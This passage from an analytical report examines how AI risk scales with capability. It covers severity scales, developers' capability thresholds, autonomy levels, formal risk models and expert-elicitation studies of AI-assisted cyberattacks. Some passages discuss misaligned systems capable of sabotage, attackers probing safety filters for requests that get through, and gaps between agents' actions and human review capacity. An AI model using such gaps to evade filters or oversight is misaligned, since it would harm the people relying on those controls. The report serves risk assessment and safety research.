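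Saeri and colleagues had good reasons for much of their survey's design. They asked for distributions because a single category per expert would have hidden how unsure each one was and how differently they pictured the possible harms. They wanted one scale that could cover deaths, money, civil rights, democracy and privacy, and five levels were few enough for people to use across 24 risks and two scenarios. In a pilot, six experts talked through their answers and objected that $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophic loss. The researchers raised it to $100 billion, which left no level for a $50 billion loss, but they judged that adding a sixth level was not worth the trouble.

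They also admit that a level may not represent the same severity for different harms. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, shares the top level with a million deaths but might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths. All this supports collecting distributions on a five-level scale, but not treating the levels as equally spaced, as the average does.

A safer summary is the chance of reaching each level or worse. In the illustrative distribution, there is an 80% chance of at least minor harm, 50% of at least substantial harm, 20% of at least severe harm and 5% of catastrophe. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots one such chance, that of significant harm, on its vertical axis and average severity on its horizontal axis. Renumbering the severities would move the points only horizontally. If one risk has a higher chance than another at every cut-off, its average will be higher under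 any severity values that rise with each level. If the order of the two risks changes between cut-offs, which one has the higher average depends on the values chosen.

### Scales with a fixed factor per level

Engineers have scales on which a level does correspond to a size. A safety integrity level (SIL) rates an automatic protective system, such as the emergency shut-off in a chemical plant, by how much it reduces a risk. For systems that rarely have to act, the levels are:

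| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10–100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100–1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000–100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level once in 10 years without a shut-off, and the plant's owner will tolerate one accident in 5,000 years. The shut-off must reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it needs SIL 2. Nobody can renumber these levels arbitrarily, because each one stands for a range of a measurable quantity.

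The tenfold step applies to the boundaries between levels, though. Two shut-offs that reduce risk by factors of 110 and 900 are both SIL 2, while two with factors of 990 and 1,010 are at different levels. Risk reduction can also be hard to measure, especially for software. People sometimes call a system SIL 3 because its developers followed the standard procedure for that level, which is evidence that they took care but not that the system has a particular failure rate.

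A developer could rate AI safeguards in the same way. A filter that stops nineteen harmful attempts in twenty reduces successful attempts twentyfold, which would fall within the SIL 1 range. But people who want to misuse a model look for requests that get through and share them, so a failure rate from testing is less trustworthy for a filter than for a tank's pressure shut-off.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale rates events from 0 to 7, and its designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. When Japan's nuclear regulator raised its rating of the Fukushima accident from 5 to 7 in April 2011, the number rose by 40%, but the severity it was meant to represent rose about a hundredfold.

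For large accidents, the levels correspond to the amount of radioactive material released. Many lesser events involve no release, and experts rate them partly by how many safety barriers failed, so the factor of ten is more of a judgement for those events. The top level also has no upper limit, so Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7, although Chernobyl released several times as much material.

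### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

AI developers use levels mainly to decide when to strengthen their safeguards. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). The companies could base these thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a system, as long as it was possible to assess whether a system had crossed them.

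Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds.

| Threshold | What crosses it | Anthropic's main planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Filters, access controls, bounties for finding weaknesses, security for the model |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists | At least the same protections, over a wider set of uses |
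| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance on a system with wide access and some capacity for sabotage | Published reports on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk |
| Automated research | Replacement of the company's research staff, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of behaviour |

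The two weapons thresholds are clearly ranked, and Anthropic recommends a higher standard of protection for novel weapons. But the ratio of risk between them isn't obvious, because the number of people who could act, the severity of the harm and the resources needed all differ. The threshold for known weapons concerns individuals and groups with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, while the one for novel weapons concerns well-funded teams and harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19.

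The threshold for misaligned systems, meaning systems that act against their developers' or users' intentions, depends partly on exposure. A company could cross it by relying more heavily on an existing model and giving it access to more sensitive assets, without training a better one.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie safeguards to capabilities. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented new routes. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the step from High to Critical is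 a change in the kind of danger and doesn't imply a particular multiple of risk, because a new route to severe harm could be less likely to succeed than an existing one with AI assistance.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. They cover misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, the acceleration or automation of AI research, and misalignment. Some of the levels refer to added expected harm, which makes them closer to thresholds for risk itself. All three companies track whether models can help with weapons or automate AI research, but a "level" in one framework has no fixed equivalent in the others.

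*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the original 2023 policy set out the mitigations needed at each capability level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those mitigations in place before reaching the next level. A threshold gives staff a deadline and avoids imposing burdensome controls on less capable models. Anthropic calls this approach "proportional", but the term is loose because the policy doesn't measure the proportion between risk and protection.

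In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it planned to increase its safeguards in steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The thresholds are compatible with both smooth and sudden change, so they can't be evidence for either.

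The policy's history also shows how much judgement goes into placing a threshold. The 2023 version treated an early ability to replicate and adapt without help as grounds for stronger protection. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't justify the stronger standard, and made the threshold a checkpoint that prompts more testing. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define each set of thresholds one level ahead, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It has since stopped prescribing a fixed list of controls for each future level because it found this too rigid, and now asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low.

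One of Anthropic's thresholds does contain a number, but its meaning depends on the axis used to measure progress. "Double the rate of progress" means two years' worth of progress in one. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, so at double the rate they would multiply it by about 81 (9 × 9). On a logarithmic axis, 81 is twice as far from 1 as 9 is. Someone who took "double" to mean twice the usual factor would put the threshold at 18.

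A company can also cross this threshold before any particular model does. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in a report on its newest model, dated the day before, the company had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but only the one about the model could be plotted on a chart of AI systems.

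Raman and colleagues note that a capability threshold can contain a decision about tolerable risk without stating it. They also discuss a proposal to define thresholds directly by likelihood and impact. This would make the decision explicit, but estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters range so widely that they may not produce a clear cutoff. A capability threshold is easier to check in principle, but in February 2026 Anthropic reported that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated research was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

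*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security company Irregular, offers a way to judge risk from levels without treating the levels as quantities. Testers measure how often a system succeeds at tasks of increasing difficulty, then find where its success rate falls to a chosen cut-off, such as 10%. The level depends on the cut-off. A system that succeeds 98, 85, 45, 12 and 3% of the time at five difficulty levels is at level 4 with a cut-off of 10% and at level 2 with a cut-off of 50%.

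Separately, analysts work out which combinations of abilities would make a particular attack possible. A system poses that risk if it meets every requirement of at least one combination. Irregular's example is an autonomous attack on a large corporate network. A system that can only write deceptive emails doesn't pose this risk, however good the emails are, but the danger rises sharply once it also has basic skills in exploiting software and moving through a network.

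This method only checks whether each level is at least as high as the requirement, so renumbering the levels and the requirements together doesn't change the result. But the result is only a yes or no, and estimating the size of the risk would also require knowing how often people attempt the attack and how much damage it does.

### Does risk rise with autonomy?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the more control people give up to an AI agent, the more risks arise. It distinguishes five levels of control. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it chooses which tool to run and how, and at the fourth, it controls which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

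They collected statements about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and identified 14 values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They show risk rising with autonomy for nine of these values, without an opposing benefit. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they show both rising risk and an opposing benefit. They also mark seven of the 14 as having risks that come from the underlying model and are present at every level.

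In its discussion of accuracy, the analysis describes what errors can do at different levels. A mistake by a simple system might lead to the wrong choice of tool. In a multi-step agent, errors can build on one another, and in a fully autonomous one they can produce results unrelated to what people wanted. This is a plausible reason to expect risk to rise, and perhaps to accelerate. But the analysis doesn't give an error rate for any level or measure how much harm errors cause, so we can't calculate how many times riskier one level is than another.

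The passage on security comes closest to describing a threshold. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for instance, block communication with outsiders. At the fifth, the agent can create security breaches that the developers didn't foresee. Losing that control is a difference in kind, but how much harm it adds depends on the agent's surroundings. A coding assistant that writes and tests a script on an isolated computer fits the definition of the fifth level in Mitchell and colleagues' table, but it could easily be less dangerous than a fourth-level agent with access to a bank account. Elsewhere they define full autonomy more narrowly, as running code beyond predefined constraints, which would exclude the isolated assistant.

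They also cite a false alarm in which American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a strong argument for keeping a human check on such decisions, though we can't infer from one near miss how often the check prevents disaster.

"More risks" could also mean either more kinds of risk or greater expected harm. The arrows mainly support the reading that there are more kinds of risk, and adding them up would give a minor inconsistency the same weight as a death. Mitchell and colleagues make a reasonable case that risk rises with the level, at least when other things stay the same. Drawing a curve would require estimating the harm at each of the five levels for the same tasks, number of uses and safeguards.

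## Mathematical models linking capability to risk

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) shows risk rising with capability, but its curves are labelled as illustrative only. A mathematical model that specifies how capability leads to harm can be used to derive the shape of the curve. That shape is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, and most of the models below fail in a fairly predictable way.

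### Chains of steps

Many harmful projects, like many useful ones, need every one of a series of steps to succeed. A cyberattack might require someone to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, avoid detection and move through the network. If there are $n$ steps and each succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that the whole project succeeds is

$$P = p^n.$$

| Success per step | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
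|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 80% | 11% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 90% makes success on the whole task about 350 times more likely. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% has little effect, because the whole task already succeeds about 90% of the time.

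The shape of this curve depends on the horizontal axis. The curve gets steeper all the way to 100% if the axis is the success rate per step, but it eventually flattens if the axis is capability and each level removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. For a ten-step chain that starts at 90% success per step, overall success then goes from 35% to 90% to 99%. On the capability axis, the curve is steepest where the error rate per step is near $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of steps. About 37% of attempts succeed at that point if the chain is long. Making the chain ten times as long shifts the curve one level to the right.

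Under the same formula, risk can also fall as reliability rises. If the ten steps are an agent's ordinary work on a company's live database, and any mistake does damage, the chance of damage is $1-p^{10}$. This falls from 65% to 10% as per-step reliability rises from 90% to 99%. A more reliable agent therefore causes fewer accidents but would be more useful to an attacker. We can't tell from the formula which effect is larger.

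Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task a model can finish with a chosen probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps if its reliability per step is 90%, 69 steps if it is 99%, and 693 steps if it is 99.9%. The last two models would differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, although one can finish tasks ten times as long. This is a good reason not to infer from a nearly flat benchmark score that risk has stopped changing.

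### Where the chain model breaks down

The formula assumes that reliability stays constant throughout the task and that nobody corrects mistakes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the first assumption to METR's measurements of task length. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the half-life by analogy with radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%.

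This model predicts that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50% success. METR had estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% lengths between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% lengths across models. Success therefore declines more gradually with task length than a single constant failure rate predicts.

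One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and Ord had moved towards this view by 2026. However, Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has 99% reliability per step on half of its tasks and 80% on the other half. Its average success rate is 51% on ten-step tasks and 41% on twenty-step tasks. If every task had the same constant reliability per step, the twenty-step rate would be 51% squared, or 26%. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable as it goes on, although its reliability is constant within each task.

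Running each task several times helps to separate these explanations. If an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs should be a quarter of the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in a single run. This holds however much the tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the single-run length was, on average, only about 2.3 or 2.4 times the four-run length. In Zhao's model, this implies that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what the single-run curve seemed to suggest.

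But that conclusion holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this on two openly available reasoning models in four experiments, each comparing a task with a version that had twice as many steps. The assumption failed in these tests, because accuracy on the shared opening steps was lower in the longer version every time. Much of the difference came from the longer lists that the models had to read.

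Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier mistakes can also make it less reliable later in a task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The models had all the knowledge they needed and didn't have to plan. The largest, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 steps. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the conversation history, models made more mistakes afterwards. Greater size didn't prevent this, but reasoning before answering did. The reasoning version of GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps.

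Error correction can change the curve even more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asks a language model for each move separately and repeats the question until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

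$$p_{\text{vote}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With 99% accuracy per answer and no voting, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero. Requiring an answer to lead by three votes raises the chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error and found that relatively small models without special reasoning training were sufficient.

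Voting works when the correct answer is the most likely one at each step. If the model usually makes the same mistake, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win. Someone also has to divide the task into suitable steps, which is easy for this puzzle and much harder for a cyberattack. Still, a system built around a model can become far more reliable without any change to the model, so a risk curve based only on the model's own error rate can be badly wrong.

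### Apparent jumps and real ones

The chain formula also applies to a single answer when scoring is all-or-nothing. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. That claim made it seem more plausible that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly.

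*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability $p$. An all-or-nothing test measures its chance of getting every digit right, $p^5$, while a test that counts mistakes measures its expected number of wrong digits, $5(1-p)$.

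| Success per digit | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The right-hand column shows that the model was already getting half the digits right when its score in the middle column was still close to zero, which is why the ability seems to appear suddenly there. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic. Performance jumped under all-or-nothing scoring but improved smoothly when they counted the edits needed to correct each answer. When they added more test questions, they also found that the small models sometimes got answers completely right, which a shorter test had missed.

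The paper then examined claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, one for multiple-choice questions and one that required an exact match. The paper's formula treats the parts of an answer as independent. The paper acknowledges that this isn't true, but the formula's predictions resembled the published curves.

A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general formula for models of scale $s$:

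$$A_s = \mathbb{P}(Z_s > \tau)$$

Here $Z_s$ is the model's underlying score, $\tau$ is the pass mark and $A_s$ is the share of attempts that pass. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 60. As the average score rises from 40 to 80 in steps of 10, the pass rate goes from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appear once a model's error in predicting text falls to a certain point, even with continuous scoring. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), models trained from different random starting points can also fall into two separate groups. Averaging them would make the change look gradual, so a poor choice of statistics can hide a jump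 as well as create one.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks at the same point in several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary. This is evidence of a real reorganisation during training, but changes in a small model's vocabulary are very different from dangerous abilities in a large one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it remains unclear which changes in behaviour reflect changes inside the model.

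An all-or-nothing score may be the right way to measure risk. Malicious software with four of its five essential parts working may do no damage, so harm can jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Partial credit is more useful for forecasting, because testers who see that a model gets 80% of the parts right have some warning before it starts to produce working attacks.

### Attempts, success and damage

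Even a smooth improvement can cause risk to accelerate if it affects several factors at once. A simple model of expected harm from deliberate misuse is

$$R = N \times q \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $q$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ is the average damage from a successful one. With 100 attempts, a 10% chance of success and damage of $1 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Doubling one factor doubles the loss. Doubling all three raises it eightfold, to $80 million, because $2^3 = 8$.

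Greater capability can raise several risk factors at once, and their effects multiply. For example, easier access to a model could increase the number of attempted attacks, better coding could make each one more likely to succeed, and greater autonomy could let a successful attack spread further. If capability raises each factor by 30%, the expected loss rises by about 120%. An assessment that varies one factor at a time could easily miss this combined effect.

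The eightfold steps can't continue, because three doublings take the chance of success from 10% to 80%, and a fourth would take it above 100%. Further growth has to come mainly from more attempts or greater damage. Defenders may also respond to early losses, which would reduce the chance of success even if the model kept improving.

The result also depends on how assessors calculate the averages. Suppose half of the 100 attempts come from skilled attackers, who succeed 20% of the time and cause $10 million of damage per success. The other half come from beginners, who succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million per success. The expected loss is $101 million. Multiplying 100 by the average success rate, 11%, and the average of the two damage figures, $5.5 million, gives only $60.5 million, because the attackers most likely to succeed also do the most damage. The formula gives the right answer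 if $D$ is the average damage over successful attacks, here about $9.2 million.

Multiplying probabilities doesn't always require the events to be independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calculates the chance of a catastrophe that leads to permanent ruin by multiplying the chance of the catastrophe by the chance of permanent ruin given that catastrophe. This follows from the definition of conditional probability. But the calculation leaves out a gradual and permanent loss of human control without any catastrophe, which needs a separate term.

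The conditional probability can also be misleading on its own. Suppose new safeguards reduce the chance of a recoverable catastrophe from 8% to 4% and the chance of an irrecoverable one from 2% to 1.5%. Both kinds have become less likely, but the share of catastrophes that are irrecoverable has risen from 20% to 27%. Someone who tracked only that share would conclude that the safeguards had made matters worse.

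### Several axes rising together

Organisations sometimes multiply ratings instead of measured quantities. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) gives companies a formula for deciding how strictly to control an AI product:

$$\text{risk} = \text{criticality} \times \text{autonomy} \times \text{permission} \times \text{impact}$$

The alliance is a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing and AI. Criticality is how much the company depends on the system, and autonomy is how far the system can act without approval. Permission is what it can read, change or run, and impact is the greatest plausible harm from one incident.

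The document describes a five-point scale, but its scoring table has only three ratings: 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. The table below extends the formula to five ratings so that its shape is clearer.

| Rating | Only one axis changes, others at 2 | All four axes change |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 24 | 81 |
| 4 | 32 | 256 |
| 5 | 40 | 625 |

The score rises linearly with any one rating, but with the fourth power of the rating when all four rise together, which is superlinear but not exponential. On a radar plot, the polygon would grow evenly outwards, and its area would rise only with the square of the ratings.

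The published example shows that such scores can contain errors. The document gives ratings of 3, 2, 3 and 3 to an agent that can change access policies on a company's live systems. It lists the score as 48, but the product of those ratings is 54. No four ratings from 1 to 3 multiply to 48, though 4, 3, 2 and 2 do.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) emphasises that small improvements to one factor can substantially reduce the total. Lowering the agent's autonomy from 2 to 1, perhaps by requiring a person to approve every change, would halve its score from 54 to 27. If the ratings were added rather than multiplied, the score would fall only from 11 to 10. Multiplication is more plausible here, because an approval step should matter more for an agent with access to critical systems than for one that drafts advertisements. But whether the approval step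 halves the risk depends on how often the person would catch a dangerous change, which the ratings don't measure.

Because the formula multiplies ranks, which system looks more dangerous can also depend on the numbers assigned to low, medium and high. A system rated (3, 1, 1, 3) scores 9, and one rated (2, 2, 2, 2) scores 16. If low, medium and high were worth 1, 3 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the scores would be 100 and 81, and the order would reverse. The formula also counts permissions and autonomy twice, because the alliance tells assessors to judge impact given the permissions and autonomy the company has granted. The alliance does advise assessors to keep the four ratings alongside the combined score.

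*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects more generally to multiplying every factor that contributes to risk. The product is zero if any factor is zero, but a system without direct access to the outside world can still cause harm through people who act on its output. The alliance's scale avoids this particular problem by starting at 1.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that AI systems are most dangerous when they combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes stricter requirements for systems that are strong in more of these properties.

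To compare the two approaches, we can rate systems from 1 to 5 on each of Aguirre's three properties and count 4 or more as high. We invented the scale and the cut-off for this comparison.

| Autonomy, generality, intelligence | Product | Properties rated high |
|---|---:|---:|
| (3, 3, 3) | 27 | 0 |
| (5, 5, 1) | 25 | 2 |
| (5, 5, 3) | 75 | 2 |
| (5, 5, 4) | 100 | 3 |

The product rises evenly with the third property, while the result of the overlap model changes abruptly between 3 and 4. The overlap model makes sense for a system that escapes human control, which would have to act alone, handle unfamiliar problems and outwit people trying to stop it. It fits deliberate misuse less well, because the person misusing a specialised system can supply the autonomy and generality it lacks.

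A smooth formula can imitate the overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests a logistic curve in which factors contribute both separately and in pairs. For two factors $x$ and $y$, each from 0 to 1, a version with invented coefficients is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(-4+x+y+4xy)}}.$$

The score is 2% when both factors are 0, 5% when one is 1 and the other is 0, and 88% when both are 1. It rises continuously between these points and is 12% when both factors are 0.5, but it would look like a threshold to anyone who tested only combinations of 0 and 1. The article stresses that neither the form of its equation nor the coefficients come from data.

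### When both attackers and defenders improve

The formulas for misuse so far hold defences constant, but defenders can use better AI too. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more in a technology, this can favour attackers at first and defenders later. They called this offensive-then-defensive scaling. In a ground war, for example, a small defending army leaves gaps along the border that an attacker can pass through. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually cover the whole border.

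A simplified model shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program contains 10 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability $q$. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker needs at least one that the defender missed. For each flaw, the chance of this is $q(1-q)$, so the chance of a successful attack is

$$P = 1-\left[1-q(1-q)\right]^{10}.$$

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance of a successful attack |
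|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

At low capability, attackers and defenders find few flaws and rarely the same ones, so better tools mostly give attackers more flaws to exploit. As capability grows, defenders come to find nearly every flaw attackers could use. Risk therefore rises and then falls even though both sides always have the same capability, which could explain the humped curve.

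The fall in risk depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find. If they repair only 80% of those flaws in time, the chance of a successful attack is still about 90% when both sides find 99% of all flaws, so risk hardly falls after its peak. New software can also add flaws faster than defenders remove them, and an attacker may get a better model before defenders do.

The argument also holds only if there is something defenders can saturate, such as a border or a finite set of flaws. It applies less readily to biological weapons. AI might help both to design a pathogen and to develop a vaccine, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to millions. A curve measured for cyberattacks would therefore be poor evidence about biological risk, even if the same AI model helped with both kinds of attack.

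### Capability minus control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also compares capability with people's ability to control it. It defines a gap at time $t$ as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t).$$

$C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences. $C_{\text{control}}$ stands for how well developers, institutions and technical safeguards can evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens.

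One quantity can be meaningfully subtracted from another only if both have the same unit. One possible unit is risky actions per day, which can measure both how many a company's agents propose and how many its staff can properly check. In this invented example, the agents propose 50% more each year, while the company adds enough staff each year to check another 20 a day.

| Year | Actions proposed per day | Actions staff can check | Gap | Unchecked actions |
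|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | −50 | 0 |
| 1 | 150 | 170 | −20 | 0 |
| 2 | 225 | 190 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | 338 | 210 | 128 | 128 |

The gap grows every year, but staff can check everything until the second year. If only unchecked actions cause harm, the risk curve is flat until capability overtakes control and then rises quickly. A company that looked only at past incidents would see no reason to hire more reviewers until it already had too few.

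Knowing whether the gap is widening or constant is therefore not enough to tell whether control is adequate. If the company started with a gap of 35 and added staff just fast enough to keep it there, 35 actions would go unchecked every day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this point and also notes that a total can hide a shortfall in one area. The company might have 60 spare checks a day for payments but be 35 short for software changes. The total would be a surplus of 25, but dangerous code could still get through.

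Counting checks can also overstate how much control a company has. Reviewers need enough information and time to judge an action, and the authority to stop it. If they approve everything because they are overwhelmed, having a named person supervise the system gives the company little protection.

Outside such narrow cases, there is no agreed unit for subtracting control from capability. Putting two unrelated indices on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't help, since a capability of 0.7 and a control rating of 0.8 could measure different things. The equations in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* are useful for deciding what to measure, but the paper states that they are "not evidence that capabilities are actually outpacing control".

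### The shapes and their conditions

The table gives the shape each mechanism produces when its condition holds. Several mechanisms can operate at once. For instance, an attacker might have to complete a chain of steps to succeed, while defenders' investment changes how hard each step is.

| Mechanism | Shape as capability rises | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Every step must succeed | Steep, then flat, if each level removes the same share of errors | Steps are independent and equally reliable, and nobody corrects mistakes |
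| Any mistake causes harm | Falling | The number of steps and the damage from a mistake stay the same |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Apparent jump | The underlying skill improves smoothly; the harm itself jumps only if partial success is harmless |
| Attempts × success × damage | Straight line if one factor rises, cubic if all three rise in proportion | Success stays below 100% and damage is averaged over successful attempts |
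| Four multiplied ratings | Straight line along one axis, fourth power along all four | Ratings reflect real ratios and don't count the same factor twice |
| Overlap of several properties | Jump when the last property becomes high | The harm requires all of them, and people can't supply the missing ones |
| Attack against defence | Rise, then fall | Weaknesses are limited in number, and defenders keep up and repair them in time |
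| Capability minus control | Flat, then rising | Both have the same unit, and harm occurs only where control falls short |

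## Expert estimates of risk at different capability levels

To draw a risk curve from a formula such as attempts × success × damage, researchers need a number for each term, but there are no records of attacks made with AI systems that don't exist yet. They therefore describe a system to experts by the hardest task it can do, and ask how likely a harmful outcome would be if attackers had it. They repeat the question with harder and harder tasks, then draw a line through the answers to get an estimated risk curve.

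### A two-hour pilot

The research organisation SaferAI tried this in 2025, in the pilot study from which Murray and colleagues got their malware estimates. The organisers chose five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles with a recorded time for the fastest human team on each. The fastest times for the five puzzles ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

The organisers invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, seven answered every question, and the organisers set aside the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle, including five for discussion in one of two groups.

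The first group thought many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The second thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real operations, where many problems are tangled together. Three members of the first group gave estimates averaging 28%, 42%, 39% and 58% for the first four puzzles. Two members of the second group gave estimates averaging 25.5%, 27.5% and 30% for the first three. This disagreement about what the puzzles measure accounts for much of the width of the 40–65% range for the most capable model. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles wouldn't help.

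The set-up may also have pushed the estimates upwards. The experts saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. All of them started from the same 25% baseline, which came from forecasters in another study. One expert first answered 75% for the easiest puzzle and changed it to 30% after the discussion. Discussion can correct a misreading in this way, but it can also pull people towards the rest of their group.

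### From one step to a whole attack

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended the approach to complete attacks. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, and they break a successful attack into steps that must all work. Experts then estimate each quantity at about five capability levels.

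The method defines "the hardest task a model can do" as one at which the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten, while also being able to do everything easier and usually failing at anything harder. Experts are free to infer what else such a model could do. The method fills the gaps between levels by interpolation, drawing a line between neighbouring estimates.

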